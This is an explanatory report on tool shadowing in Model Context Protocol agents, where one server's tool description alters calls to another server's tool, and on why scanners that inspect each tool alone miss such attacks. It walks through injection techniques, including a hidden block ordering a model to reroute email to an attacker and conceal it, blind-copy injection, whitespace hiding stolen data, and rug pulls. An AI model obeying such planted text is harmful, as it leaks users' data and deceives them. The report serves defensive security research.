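# Detecting Tool Shadowing and Cross-Server Interference by Analyzing Tool Sets Jointly

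## How one agent comes to read the tools of several servers

Tool shadowing is an attack on AI agents in which text supplied with one tool changes how the agent uses another supplier's tool. It requires a single agent to be connected to tools from several independent suppliers, which is now common. Agents often make these connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 with *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). Security researchers have built scanners that check the text that servers supply for signs of the attack, and some of these scanners examine all of an agent's tools together. Understanding how they work requires knowing which texts an agent receives and who supplies them.

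### Hosts, clients and servers

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, which may look up a record in a database, read a file or send an email. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

MCP divides this arrangement into a host, servers and clients. The host is the application that the user works with, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It holds the conversation and passes it to the model. A server is a program that offers tools. Some MCP servers run on a company's own platform, but the developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, pointed out that they are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers. Each client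 is a component inside the host that manages the connection to one server. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the editor Visual Studio Code creates one client when a user connects it to the server of Sentry, an error-tracking service, and a second when the user adds a server for local files. Security writers, including Willison, often call the whole application the client.

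### What a server returns when asked for its tools

A client finds out what tools a server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of tool definitions. Under the specification's *Tools* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a definition includes a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which lists the tool's parameters, their types and which are required, in machine-readable form. The specification gives the example of `get_weather`, which has a one-line description about getting the current weather for a place. Its schema has one required parameter, `location`, with its own short description (a city name or zip code). A server can add other fields, such as a display title and annotations about the tool's behaviour.

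To use a tool, the model writes a call containing the tool's name and values for its parameters, known as arguments. The client sends the call to the server as a `tools/call` request, the server runs its code, and the result goes back through the client and the host into the model's input. The model chooses which tool to call based on the user's request and the tool descriptions, so server developers have good reason to write descriptions that steer it. Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools* asks them to explain what a tool does, when the model should use it and how it behaves, so even an honest description gives the model instructions.

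MCP cannot check these instructions. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that hosts should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It adds that MCP cannot enforce such principles at the protocol level and leaves the matter to the people who build hosts.

### One context for all the servers

A model produces its next words from a single input, called its context, which is text up to a fixed length. The host decides what goes into the context. Sample code in the Model Context Protocol overview shows the simplest procedure. The host asks each of its clients in turn for its server's tools, collects them all in one list, and registers that list with the conversation.

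What the model receives after that depends on the company that runs it. Anthropic has documented that its programming interface builds a system prompt, the block of standing instructions that precedes a conversation, from the tool definitions, some formatting rules and any instructions from the application's developer. In Anthropic's published template, the tool definitions come before the developer's instructions. Text from a third-party server therefore appears in the same block as the developer's instructions, and ahead of them.

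One of the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. Each client therefore connects to only one server, and the mail server's messages never travel to the calculator server. But the host puts the tool definitions from all the servers in one context, where the model processes them together, and no protocol rule restricts a tool's description to that tool. *MCP-38* (2026), a taxonomy of threats to MCP systems, lists the lack of default isolation between servers as the condition that makes shadowing possible.

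Hosts often mark which server a tool came from. The Model Context Protocol specification does not guarantee that tool names are unique across servers, so two servers may each offer a tool called `search`. It recommends that hosts put a server identifier in front of each name. This prefix helps the host send a call to the right server, but it does not limit what the author of one tool can write about another.

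Host developers could keep the servers' text and data strictly apart, at a price. Users connect several servers to one agent because they want the tools to work together. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026), a security analysis of the specification, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to read a configuration file through one server and then query a database through another; full isolation would prevent it. The paper also puts figures on the trade-off:

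| Separation between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (the MCP default) | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| User approves each flow between servers | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No flow between servers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Strict separation stopped most of the attacks, but the agent also completed about a third fewer tasks. The middle row is the default in the protocol extension the same paper proposes, so the people reporting these figures were also recommending a design. The direction of the trade-off is still plausible, because attacks and cooperation use the same channel.

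Some hosts don't load every tool definition into the model's context at once, because definitions take up space. For a large collection, Model Context Protocol's *Client best practices* compares about 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) when everything is loaded at the start with about 2,000 when definitions are loaded on demand. The guide calls loading on demand progressive discovery. The host still fetches every definition but gives the model only a search tool, which returns names and one-line descriptions. The model then requests the full definition of the tool it wants. The guide recommends switching to this method once definitions fill a set share of the context, for example 1 to 5 percent. The model may therefore see only a small part of the installed tools at any moment. The guide considers it fine to load a handful of tools all at once, in which case a second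 server's text is in the context from the first message.

### The send_email experiment

On 1 April 2025, the agent security company Invariant Labs published *MCP Security Notification*, which gave the name "tool poisoning" to placing malicious instructions in a tool's description. Tool poisoning is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that a model will process so that the model follows them as though the user had given them. Tool descriptions suit this attack because the model receives the full text, while the user typically sees only the tool's name or a short summary.

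Invariant's first experiment used only one server. Its researchers gave Cursor a tool named `add` that took two numbers to add and an extra text parameter. They wrote in its description that the model had to read certain private files and pass their contents in that parameter, and Cursor's agent did so. This attack steals data through the poisoned tool itself, so it takes nothing until the agent calls that tool.

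The second experiment involved two servers, one trusted and one malicious. It went as follows.

1. Cursor connected to both servers and obtained their tool definitions.
2. The trusted server offered `send_email`. The malicious server offered `add`, whose description began with an ordinary line about adding two numbers. Below it the researchers had written a block addressed to the model. In it they claimed that `add` had a side effect on `send_email`: as long as `add` was available, all mail had to go to one fixed address, supposedly to avoid a technical fault, and the real recipient belonged in the body of the message. They also told the model to keep this from the user, and warned of a crash and lost data if it did otherwise.
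3. Both definitions entered the model's context.
4. The user asked the agent to send an email and specified the recipient.
5. The model chose `send_email`, which was the right tool, and wrote the call. In the recipient field it put the attacker's address.
6. Cursor passed the call to the trusted server, which sent the mail where the call directed it.

According to Invariant Labs, the agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had explicitly named someone else.

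The attack did not require the agent to call `add`. The malicious server contributed only the text it sent when Cursor asked for its tools, and the function behind that text could have added numbers correctly. The trusted server did nothing wrong either. It received a well-formed request from a client entitled to make it, and because the conversation stays with the host, it could not check the recipient field against what the user wanted.

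This leaves very little for a person to notice. Invariant's researchers found the changed recipient in the interaction log only in the arguments of the call. Otherwise, the log showed a trusted tool being used for the job the user had asked for. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that hosts show users the inputs of a call before sending it, to prevent such leaks. In the first experiment, Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even its expanded dialog hid part of the input, including the stolen key.

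Invariant later demonstrated that a tool call's arguments can mislead a user even when the host displays them, in an attack Willison described a week after the first report. The researchers combined a WhatsApp server with a malicious one whose tool text made the model redirect outgoing messages to another number and append the user's message history. A long run of spaces pushed the history out of view in Cursor's dialog, which hid its horizontal scrollbar by default. The substituted phone number remained visible, so a user who checked it digit by digit could have caught the change.

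Invariant's report shows that one server's description can redirect another server's tool in a real application. The demonstration used one host and servers that the researchers built themselves. The report does not name the model or give the number of trials, and the company had its own security products to offer. This single case does not establish how often the redirection would succeed with other models, or with the models of 2026.

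### What a metadata scanner receives and reports

A metadata scanner is a program that checks the text servers supply about their tools. One example, Agent Scan from the security company Snyk, searches the user's machine for the configuration files of known hosts, such as Cursor and Claude Desktop, to find which servers each host uses. It then connects to those servers and retrieves their tool descriptions, much as a host would. It has to start local servers itself by running whatever command the configuration file contains, so it first shows the user the command and asks for consent. Snyk advises scanning untrusted configurations in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a hostile program can do little damage.

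The scanner runs some checks on the user's machine and sends the tool names and descriptions to Snyk's service for other checks. It then prints a report of the problems it found, such as suspected prompt injection or tool poisoning. Snyk publishes a reference list of issue codes. The report is also available in JSON for use by other programs. The `inspect` command prints the descriptions without analysis, so that a person can read what the model would read.

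A scanner of this type, applied to the two servers in Invariant's second experiment, would obtain the definitions of both tools, including the full hidden block. It would not obtain the user's request or the altered call, and the attack left a trace only in that call. The table shows how the texts are distributed.

| | Description of `send_email` | Description of `add` | User's request | Arguments of the email call |
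|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Usually a summary | Usually a summary | Yes | Only as far as the host displays them |
| Model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted server | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Malicious server | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata scanner | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Only the model, the host that supplies its context, and the scanner have both descriptions in full. Before any tool is called, the scanner has to infer from these descriptions that a later call would go wrong.

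A single scan covers only the descriptions as they stood when the scanner fetched them, and a server may change its tool list at any time. A malicious server can return a harmless description until the user has approved it and a poisoned one afterwards, which Invariant Labs calls a rug pull. As a defence, Invariant Labs recommended pinning, in which the host stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the description, and compares it with a fresh one before using the tool. For companies, Snyk offers a background mode that repeats the scan at regular intervals and sends the results to a central point for the security team.

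## What tool shadowing is and how it differs from other interference

The redirected email in Invariant Labs' second experiment had three features, which together define tool shadowing:

1. The text that called for the change came from one server, A.
2. The changed call went to a tool of another server, B.
3. The user had not asked for the change.

A call counts as changed if the agent would have written it differently, or not at all, without A's text in its context. The attacker may replace one value, such as the email's recipient, add a value the user never mentioned, or cause an extra call to B's tool. Invariant Labs and most later writers also assume that A's author means harm. A host or scanner cannot observe an author's motives, so in practice the definition has to use only the three conditions.

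The definition distinguishes between servers rather than tools because a developer may reasonably give instructions about all of its own tools. For example, the developer of a database server might write in the query tool's description that the agent should list the tables first. This affects how the agent uses the listing tool, but the same developer supplies both tools, and a user who installs the server accepts that developer's account of how they work together. The developer of a calculator server has no such authority over someone else's mail server.

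An added value is harder to notice than a replaced one. *Securing LLM Superpowers* (2025), an article from the cloud security company Netskope, describes a third-party weather tool with a hidden instruction to add a blind-copy recipient to every email. The intended reader still gets the message, so nobody notices a missing email. In Netskope's version, the attacker repeats the instruction in the result that the tool returns after a forecast. *MCP-38*, which uses the same example, also counts instructions in results as shadowing, along with instructions that gradually shift the agent's goals over several interactions. A metadata scanner does not receive instructions placed in results.

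Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested a similar email redirection on Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. They ran it five times for each pairing of host and model, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first three hosts and only Claude Sonnet 4 on Claude Desktop, which did not support the others. On Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, the attack succeeded except for one failure, with GPT-4o on Windsurf. Claude Desktop sometimes blocked the call and displayed a notice that the request appeared to violate its usage policy, and at other times displayed the notice but made the call anyway. Li and Gao present these runs as evidence that the attack is feasible and make no claim about how often it would succeed.

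### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems that arise from connecting an agent to tools from different sources are easily confused with shadowing. They differ in where the harmful text appears and which tool does the harm.

| Type | Where the harmful text sits | Which tool does the harm | Must the agent call the attacker's tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained poisoning | Metadata of the attacker's tool | The attacker's tool | Yes |
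| Tool shadowing | Metadata of the attacker's tool | Another server's tool | No |
| Name collision | The name of the attacker's tool, sometimes with a misleading description | The attacker's tool | Yes |
| Steering the agent's preference | Description of the attacker's tool | The attacker's tool | Yes |
| Toxic flow | Often in content that a tool fetches, such as a web page | Legitimate tools, used in sequence | No, and the attacker may not have one |
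| Interference without an attacker | There is none | Any tool | There is no attacker |

The `add` tool in Invariant's first experiment is an example of self-contained poisoning, since it collected private files through its own extra parameter. The boundary with shadowing is less tidy than the table suggests, because an agent needs some tool to read files. Hosts such as Cursor have one built in. If the file reader came from a separate server instead, the poisoned description would cause a call to that server's tool that the user never requested, and the attack would also be shadowing. Li and Gao tested poisoned descriptions against both kinds of tool. Attacks on built-in tools had the higher success rate in seven of ten pairings of host and model, and attacks on server-supplied tools did in one. With Claude Sonnet 4 in Claude Desktop, the rates were 100 percent for built-in tools and 20 percent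 for server-supplied ones. Five runs per pairing is a small sample, but the models seem to have been less likely to use servers' tools in this way.

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term implicit tool poisoning for an attack in which instructions in one tool's metadata lead the agent to perform a malicious operation with another tool, which is legitimate and has high privileges. The agent never calls the tool that contains the instructions. In the paper's setting, the two tools belong to different servers, so these attacks are also shadowing.

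A name collision can do harm without any persuasive text. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each offered a tool called `send_email`. Cursor put the server's name in front of each tool name, and the model chose the correct tool. Cursor then ignored the prefix and ran the first `send_email` in its list, which followed the order of the servers in the user's configuration file, so the call went to the wrong server. An attacker whose server is listed first receives the call, including the message and its recipient, whereas in shadowing the call goes to the server that the user intended.

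An attacker can also write a description that makes the agent prefer the attacker's tool over competing ones. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy that sorts MCP threats by where a defence against them belongs, calls this selection inducement, and mentions enticing descriptions, high priority values and false claims of premium quality. In one MCP-38 scenario, the agent hands payment details to the attacker's own tool, which records them while appearing to work normally.

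Toxic flows are possible sequences of individually acceptable tool calls that an attacker could use to leak data or cause damage, even if no tool description is malicious.

### Two meanings of one word

In programming, a variable shadows another when it has the same name and hides it. Some security researchers use "tool shadowing" similarly, for a malicious tool that takes the place of a legitimate one by using an identical or similar name. Others follow Invariant Labs and use the term for text that changes how another server's tool is used. A definition that Willison quoted in April 2025 combined the two meanings, describing a malicious server that could "override or intercept calls made to a trusted one".

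Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MCPSecBench*, a benchmark of 17 attacks on MCP systems, use the word for impersonation. They write the attack as a formula:

p → t′ ⟹ Violates(p, t′, r)

Here p is the user's prompt, t′ is the shadow tool that runs in response, r is the result, and Violates is true when the result breaches the safety constraints for that prompt. So the shadow tool itself runs and does something the user did not want. Their formula for tool name squatting, in which an attacker registers a name close to a legitimate one, has almost the same form, and their shadow server also relies on similar names. Invariant's email attack does not fit the shadowing formula, because the genuine `send_email` ran and the attacker's tool never did.

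MCP-38 contains both senses, in two entries that are hard to tell apart. MCP-13, "Tool Shadowing / Name Spoofing", covers tools whose names or descriptions are written to make the agent choose them, including same-named tools on two servers. The summary table describes MCP-14, "Cross-Server Tool Shadowing", as a name conflict across servers, which MCP-13 already includes. According to the full entry, MCP-14 is an attack in which hidden instructions stay in the model's context and change how it later uses a trusted server's tools, and the malicious server never calls the trusted tool. A reader who checks only the summary table would look for duplicate names and miss this attack.

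Earlier studies used names such as "name collision" and "shadowing attack" for overlapping ideas, and MCP-38 was meant to consolidate them. It matches MCP-13 to the shadowing attack in a toolkit by Guo and others that it calls MCPLib, which appears to be an earlier name for the toolkit described in *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, however, the shadowing attack is the altering kind, in which a malicious tool's text changes how the agent uses a legitimate tool, even if the user never invokes the malicious one.

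| Source | Altering the use of another server's tool | Taking a call through a same or similar name |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant Labs | Shadowing | No term given |
| Li and Gao | Tool shadowing | Tool confusion |
| Guo and colleagues | Shadowing attack | Malicious tool coverage attack |
| Netskope | Cross-server tool shadowing | No term given |
| *MCP-DPT* | Cross-origin violation | Tool squatting amplification |
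| Yang and colleagues | No separate entry | Tool shadowing, tool name squatting |
| *MCP-38* | Cross-server tool shadowing (full entry) | Tool shadowing / name spoofing, and the summary of cross-server tool shadowing |

A check for identical or similar names can find an impersonating tool, but it would find nothing in Invariant's experiment, because `add` and `send_email` do not resemble each other. A high detection rate for "shadowing" therefore means little to anyone comparing security products until the vendor explains which attack it tested. From here on, "tool shadowing" means altering how another server's tool is used, and "name collision" means tools having the same or confusingly similar names.

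### The multi-tool class in MCPXKIT

Guo and colleagues sort 31 attacks into four categories. In one of them, direct tool injection, the attacker writes malicious instructions into tool descriptions. This category includes single-tool attacks, which need one malicious tool and do not manipulate benign ones, and multi-tool attacks, which manipulate other suppliers' tools or coordinate several malicious ones.

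| Multi-tool attack | What happens | Success rate | Does it meet the three conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Text in one tool alters the use of a legitimate tool | 80% | Yes, across servers |
| Malicious tool coverage | A tool with a legitimate tool's name or a close variant replaces it, for instance by a claim that the original is deprecated | 100% | No, the call goes to the attacker's tool |
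| Preference manipulation | Words such as "recommended" attract the agent | 70% | No, for the same reason |
| Functional obfuscation | Vague, similar descriptions lead to the wrong choice | 50% | No, for the same reason |
| Forced execution | A tool poses as a check that must run before others | 100% | No, the extra call goes to the attacker's tool |
| Multi-tool cooperation | Two tools that look harmless separately leak data together | 30% | Only if they sit on different servers |
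| Infectious attack | The agent copies unsafe code from one tool into a new tool it writes | 70% | No, the agent makes no changed call |

The multi-tool class is therefore wider than shadowing. It is also defined differently, since two tools on one server are enough for a multi-tool attack. In Guo and colleagues' example of a cooperation attack, one tool has a parameter that collects sensitive data, and the agent carries the idea over to a second tool. If the attacker places the tools on separate servers, the first server's text changes a call to the second, and all three conditions hold even though neither server is honest.

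The success rates are rough. Guo and colleagues counted a run as successful if the agent used the malicious tool or if its output matched the attacker's aim, so the figure doesn't measure quite the same thing for every attack. In a separate test, the shadowing attack succeeded in eight of ten runs against a weather tool and seven of ten against a web-fetching tool. A difference of one run is too small to show which tool is easier to shadow.

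### Interference without an attacker

Servers can also interfere with each other when nobody intends harm. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP research, separates security problems, which involve unauthorised access or modification, from safety problems, in which a system follows valid instructions but produces an undesirable result. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes a milder problem that also involves no attacker. Tool-space interference occurs when tools or agents that are reasonable separately become less effective together. An agent may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

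The researchers' example is Magentic-One, a Microsoft system of cooperating agents, including one that browses the web and one that runs terminal commands. If a developer adds an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server, the system has to choose between the website, the command line and the server for every GitHub task. These routes do not share state. Switching to another branch of the code in the browser leaves the terminal on the old branch, and permission to use the server does not log the browser in. An agent that mixes the routes can lose track of the current state and spend its time debugging.

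To see how common the conditions for such trouble were, the researchers collected servers from two registries, Smithery and Docker MCP Hub, and started each one. Removing empty, broken and duplicate servers left 1,470. They found name collisions between 775 tools. The most common name was `search`, which appeared on 32 servers, followed by `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each. Many more names were different but easy to confuse, such as `websearch`, `web_search` and `search_web`.

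These figures describe the registries, but a collision matters only when both servers are connected to the same agent. If a user installed ten of the 1,470 servers at random, the chance of getting two or more with a tool called `search` would be about 2 percent. People do not install servers at random, though, and someone who does a lot of research may well want several search services.

The amount of text also causes interference. Most servers in the survey had four or fewer tools, but GitHub's had 91 and the largest had 256. OpenAI's guidance at the time suggested keeping fewer than 20 functions available at once, and Microsoft cited tests in which large tool sets lowered some models' performance by up to 85 percent. Tool results can also take up too much context. Half of the tools that the researchers managed to call returned 98 tokens or fewer on average, but one averaged 557,766, more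 than GPT-5's 400,000-token context. A single call that returns this much text can leave no room for work with any other server.

In its survey, Microsoft could not fully test many of the most popular servers because they require authorisation. The performance figures cover only models from 2025 or earlier, and Microsoft expected newer models to handle large sets of tools better.

Crowding of this kind is not shadowing, because no text calls for a change to another server's tool. Honest instructions can come closer. A travel server's developer might write that all amounts should be in US dollars, meaning amounts sent to the travel server, and the agent might then apply the rule to an invoice that the user wanted in euros. All three conditions hold, though nobody intended an attack. "Cross-server interference" is the wider term for any effect of one server's presence on the use of another's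 tools, and it covers both this accident and Invariant's attack. A scanner that flagged the sentence about dollars would have found a real problem, but its user would need to ask the developer for clearer wording rather than report an attack.

### Hard cases

Suppose the developer of a search server writes that the agent should use its tool instead of the search tool on another server. Although this mentions a competitor and changes what the agent does, it is preference steering because the resulting call goes to the developer's own tool. It may even be good advice. If the developer also asks the agent to pass the search results to another server's tool in a particular form, that is tool shadowing because it changes a call to the other tool.

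Ordinary office rules create a harder case. Suppose a tool description on a company's compliance server requires every email to go to the company archive as well. An employee asks the agent to write to a supplier, and the agent calls the mail server's `send_email` with the archive as an added recipient. Few people would call this an attack, even though all three conditions literally hold: the text came from the compliance server, the changed call went to the mail server, and the employee had not asked for a copy.

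The problem is the word "user" in the third condition. The employee types the requests, but the employer set up the agent and may give it standing rules. The condition should therefore be that nobody entitled to instruct the agent asked for the change. Then the employer's server is not shadowing the mail server.

Now suppose the same sentence, with the same address, appears in the description of a free weather tool that the employee found in a public registry. This is shadowing, even if the address does belong to the archive, because a stranger has no authority over the company's mail. The sentence is identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing who runs the server, who connected it to the agent and who controls the address.

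A server's name is weak evidence on these points. As MCP-38's entry on identity spoofing notes, MCP has no mandatory cryptographic check of a server's identity, and trust rests on its web address or its location on the user's computer. Control of a server can also change hands. In four public registries, Li and Gao found 1,379 links to servers that no longer existed. 212 of them pointed to GitHub accounts that anyone could register again, so a stranger could put a new server behind a familiar listing.

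The employer can avoid the ambiguity by moving the email rule out of the compliance server's description. Its administrators could set the mail server to add the archive copy after it receives a call, so the copy would not depend on the model. They could also put the rule in the host's own instructions to the model.

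## Why a check of each tool alone can miss the attack

Many security checks use per-tool inspection, in which the verdict on a tool depends on that tool alone. For example, a scanner may judge each description separately, or a registry's staff may review a server before anyone installs it. Critics usually object that an attacker's tool can be harmless alone and still do damage alongside others. "Harmless alone" can mean three different things, and a tool can fit one meaning without fitting the others.

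### Inert, innocuous or limited

A tool's text can be inert, meaning it has no effect, until a particular other tool is present. The `add` tool that redirected email in Invariant Labs' experiment is inert in an agent that cannot send email, because there is no message to redirect. It can take effect once the user installs a mail server, even though its text has not changed.

A tool's wording is innocuous if a careful reader would find nothing in it that looks like an attack. *TRUSTDESC* (2026), a paper on preventing tool poisoning, separates explicit poisoning, where the description contains malicious instructions, from implicit poisoning, where it contains nothing openly malicious and only biases the agent towards the attacker's tool. (*MCP-ITP* used "implicit" differently, for attacks in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool.) An attacker does not need writing skill to produce an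 innocuous description, because ToolHijacker, an attack that *TRUSTDESC* describes, automates the writing by treating it as an optimisation problem over a model's preferences.

A tool that cannot do harm itself, such as a calculator that cannot send email, can still be part of an attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a malicious component needs no access of its own to files or email, because it can persuade the model to call trusted tools that have that access. Most servers could not do the harm alone. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 servers for the three capabilities that one kind of data theft requires: taking in content from outside, reading private data and sending data over the network. Of these, 370 had at least one tool that could be used in such a theft, but only two had all three capabilities.

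The tools a server offers to the agent do not always show everything the server can do. A server that runs as a program on the user's computer may be able to read files, whatever its tools are for. Labeling a server "limited" is safer if it is remote or runs locally in a sandbox.

| Tool | Inert without another tool? | Innocuous in wording? | Limited in capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The `add` that stole files through its own parameter | Only in a host that gives the agent no way to read files | No | Partly: it could receive the data but relied on another tool to read the files |
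| The `add` that redirected email | Yes, without a mail tool | No | Yes |
| The free weather tool with the archive-copy rule | Yes, without a mail tool | The sentence is, but it is an odd one for a weather tool | Yes |
| A tool whose description steers the agent's preference | Yes, without a competing tool | Often | No, this tool does the harm |
| The trusted `send_email` | No, it works alone | Yes | No, it can send data out |

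The redirecting `add` is inert and limited, but anyone who reads its full text can see that it is an attack. A check of wording can therefore catch some tools that do nothing alone. The argument against inspecting each tool separately is based on the tools' effects, mainly their inertness.

### The argument premise by premise

The argument has four steps:

1. A per-tool check gives a tool the same verdict in every installed set.
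2. Whether a tool does harm depends on what else the user has installed and who supplies it.
3. The same tool can therefore do harm in one set and none in another.
4. In at least one of those sets, the check's verdict on the tool is wrong.

Premise 1 is true by definition, however sophisticated the check. For example, *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) assembled 1,440 tool descriptions for training classifiers, some of them malicious and the rest scraped from public code repositories. Each description has a fixed label, and no label means "malicious if the agent can also send email", so even a classifier that reproduced every label would give the same answer for every user. More information about the tool, such as its publisher or source code, could improve the verdict, but the verdict would still not depend on the other tools in the set.

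Premise 2 is a claim about how agents behave, and the shadowing experiments of Invariant Labs and Guo and colleagues support it.

The meaning of a reference to another tool also depends on who supplies that tool. If a database tool's description tells the agent to call `list_tables` first, that is ordinary documentation when the same server supplies `list_tables`. When the only `list_tables` in the set comes from another company's server, the same instruction sends the agent to a third party's tool. Microsoft found tools named `list_tables` on ten of the servers in its survey, so the description alone doesn't show which one its author meant.

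Step 3 requires the same tool to appear in both harmful and harmless tool sets. The database tool plausibly does. The redirecting `add` does so only in theory, because although it would not harm an agent without email, nobody has a good reason to install it there or anywhere else. A checker that called it dangerous in such an agent would be wrong about its effects but right to reject it. Most objections to the argument rely on this difference between whether a tool does harm in a particular set and whether it should be kept.

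### A proof with two tools

Here, an installed set of tools is safe if its tools would not lead the agent to do harm. Suppose {*a*} and {*b*} are each safe, but {*a*, *b*} is not. A checker that examines each tool alone approves a set if every tool in it passes.

If tools *a* and *b* are each safe alone but unsafe together, a checker that correctly judges each tool alone passes both. Its verdicts stay the same when a user installs both tools, so it approves the unsafe set {*a*, *b*}.

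In the email experiment, *a* is `add` and *b* is `send_email`. Spera (*Safety is Non-Compositional*, 2026) proves a result of this form for combinations of capabilities and acknowledges that the observation is not new to mathematics.

The checker can avoid approving the pair only by flagging at least one of the tools, which creates an error elsewhere. It has four options:

| Verdict on *a* | Verdict on *b* | Only *a* installed | Only *b* installed | Both installed |
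|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Right | Right | Misses the attack |
| Flag | Pass | False alarm | Right | Right |
| Pass | Flag | Right | False alarm | Right |
| Flag | Flag | False alarm | False alarm | Right |

Every row contains an error that reading either tool more closely would not remove. A joint check can be right in all three situations because it can give a different answer for the pair than for each tool alone.

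The proof also works if *a* and *b* each stand for everything that one server offers, so scanning server by server has the same limit. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran eight scanners over 37,288 servers, but each server was a separate input, so the scans could not show how two servers interfere with each other.

The proof does not show how often such pairs occur or how much harm each error does. For the email pair, almost anyone would flag `add`, because the false alarm affects only users who have no mail tool and want a calculator with hidden instructions about email. The choice is much harder if both tools are useful to honest people.

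### Flagging every description that gives instructions

A strict checker could catch the attack by rejecting any description that tells the agent what to do. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* lists the problems reported by its scanner mcp-scan, which Snyk now maintains as Agent Scan. According to the entry for code E003, tools should be at the agent's disposal and should not give it instructions. Code W001 is a warning about words that often accompany attacks, such as "important" and "crucial".

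The redirecting `add` would probably trigger both. Its hidden block is mostly orders to the model, and the word "important" appears four times, counting the tags around the block. A checker can detect this without any information about the user's mail server, so for crude attacks the strict checker is a good answer to the proof.

Honest developers write instructions in tool descriptions too, and Anthropic's guide encourages them to. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) sorted the descriptions of 1,856 tools by what they contained. About 65 percent stated only the tool's basic function, 27.75 percent included constraints, such as input requirements or limits on use, and 7 percent gave security guidance, such as warnings against misuse. A rule that flagged everything beyond the basic function would flag about a third of the tools,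 or roughly 17 in an agent with 50. A rule that looked only for orders would flag fewer, because not every constraint reads like an order. But the paper also proposes adding security guidance to descriptions to defend against flaws in servers' code, and a strict rule would discourage that.

The pattern rules in current scanners are narrower. In *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, Cankurt (2026) ran Cisco's mcp-scanner on 33 servers with 433 tools in total. One rule, which looks for phrases such as "you must call this tool", fired eight times across three servers (Context7, UI5 and Fiori). Each time, Cankurt found that the text only explained the order in which to call the server's own tools. Another rule flagged a browser tool because its description mentioned script tags, but the description was explaining that the tool removes them.

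Cankurt judged 21 of the scanner's 27 alerts to be false. These 21 alerts concern at most 5 percent of the 433 tools, but they make up nearly four in five of the alerts that a user would have to read. One person made these judgements, whereas Chen and colleagues had two reviewers assess each alert independently. They got a similar result for the same scanner, with 17 of 69 alerts true. They counted an alert as true only if the evidence showed a concrete vulnerable behaviour or a reachable unsafe flow, which is a demanding standard for a scanner that reads only descriptions.

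The strict checker would correctly flag the free weather tool that tells the agent to copy every email to an archive, but it would also flag the employer's compliance server, whose description has the same sentence. A convention that the employer should put such rules elsewhere could justify the second alert, and E003 reads like a convention of this kind. But an alert would then mean only that a developer had broken the convention, and the security team would still have to work out which alerts were attacks.

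A more precise per-tool check could look for text unrelated to the tool's purpose. It would catch text about email recipients in an arithmetic tool and text about the company archive in a weather tool, and it would pass the compliance server. An attacker could get around this check by choosing a tool whose subject fits the text, for example by publishing a server that looks like a compliance product.

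Suppose 100 companies each have a compliance tool whose description contains the archive-copy sentence. At 98 of them the employer supplied the tool, and at the other two it came from an attacker's look-alike server. If the descriptions are identical, a checker that reads only that text must give all 100 tools the same result. If it flags them, it catches both attacks but raises 98 false alarms. If it passes them, it misses both attacks.

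A person can supply the missing information by whitelisting a tool in mcp-scan, which then shows the tool in green even if it detects issues. The security team at each of the 98 companies could do this once, after confirming that the server is theirs. But the scanner would then also show the tool in green if it later found a real problem there.

### Knowing in advance which tools are common

A checker could know that many agents can send email without seeing a particular user's mail server, so it could treat any description that affects email as dangerous. In effect, it would test *a* together with a fixed list K of common tools instead of testing {*a*} alone. Because K is the same for every user, the verdict would still depend only on *a*. In the email case, the checker would flag *a* and pass *b*.

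This approach lets a registry catch attacks on popular kinds of tool without access to anyone's configuration. Attackers who publish a poisoned tool for strangers to install don't know what else those strangers use, so they will probably target tools that many people have. The false alarms go to users who don't have the target tool, and some of them may find the warning useful if they install that tool later.

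A list of tool names would work poorly, however. In Microsoft's survey, `send_message` appeared on only nine servers. `send_email` was not among the ten most common shared names, so at most eight servers used it. Some hosts, such as Claude Code, also add prefixes to the names. The checker would instead need to recognise kinds of tool, such as any tool that can send a message. It would still miss an attack on a company's internal tool if the list included neither that tool nor anything like it, and an attacker who knows the company may well choose such a target.

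Adding more tools to the list K catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. If K included every tool that someone might install, a note about currencies, date formats or the order of calls could affect some tool on the list. The travel server's legitimate instruction to use US dollars would then trigger an alert for every user, including those who have no invoicing tool it could affect.

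Prior knowledge does not help with the archive-copy rule. The checker's assumptions that the company has a mail tool and that the sentence would change how the agent uses it would be correct whether the employer or an attacker supplied the compliance tool. It would therefore flag all 100 and raise the same 98 false alarms, because it has no information about who may give instructions about the company's email. A joint check of the compliance and mail tools lacks this information too, so the example counts against any check that relies on the tools' text alone.

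### What per-tool inspection must miss and what it may miss

If every tool in an attack also appears unchanged in sets where it does no harm and people have good reason to want it, checking each tool alone must either miss the attack or raise false alarms.

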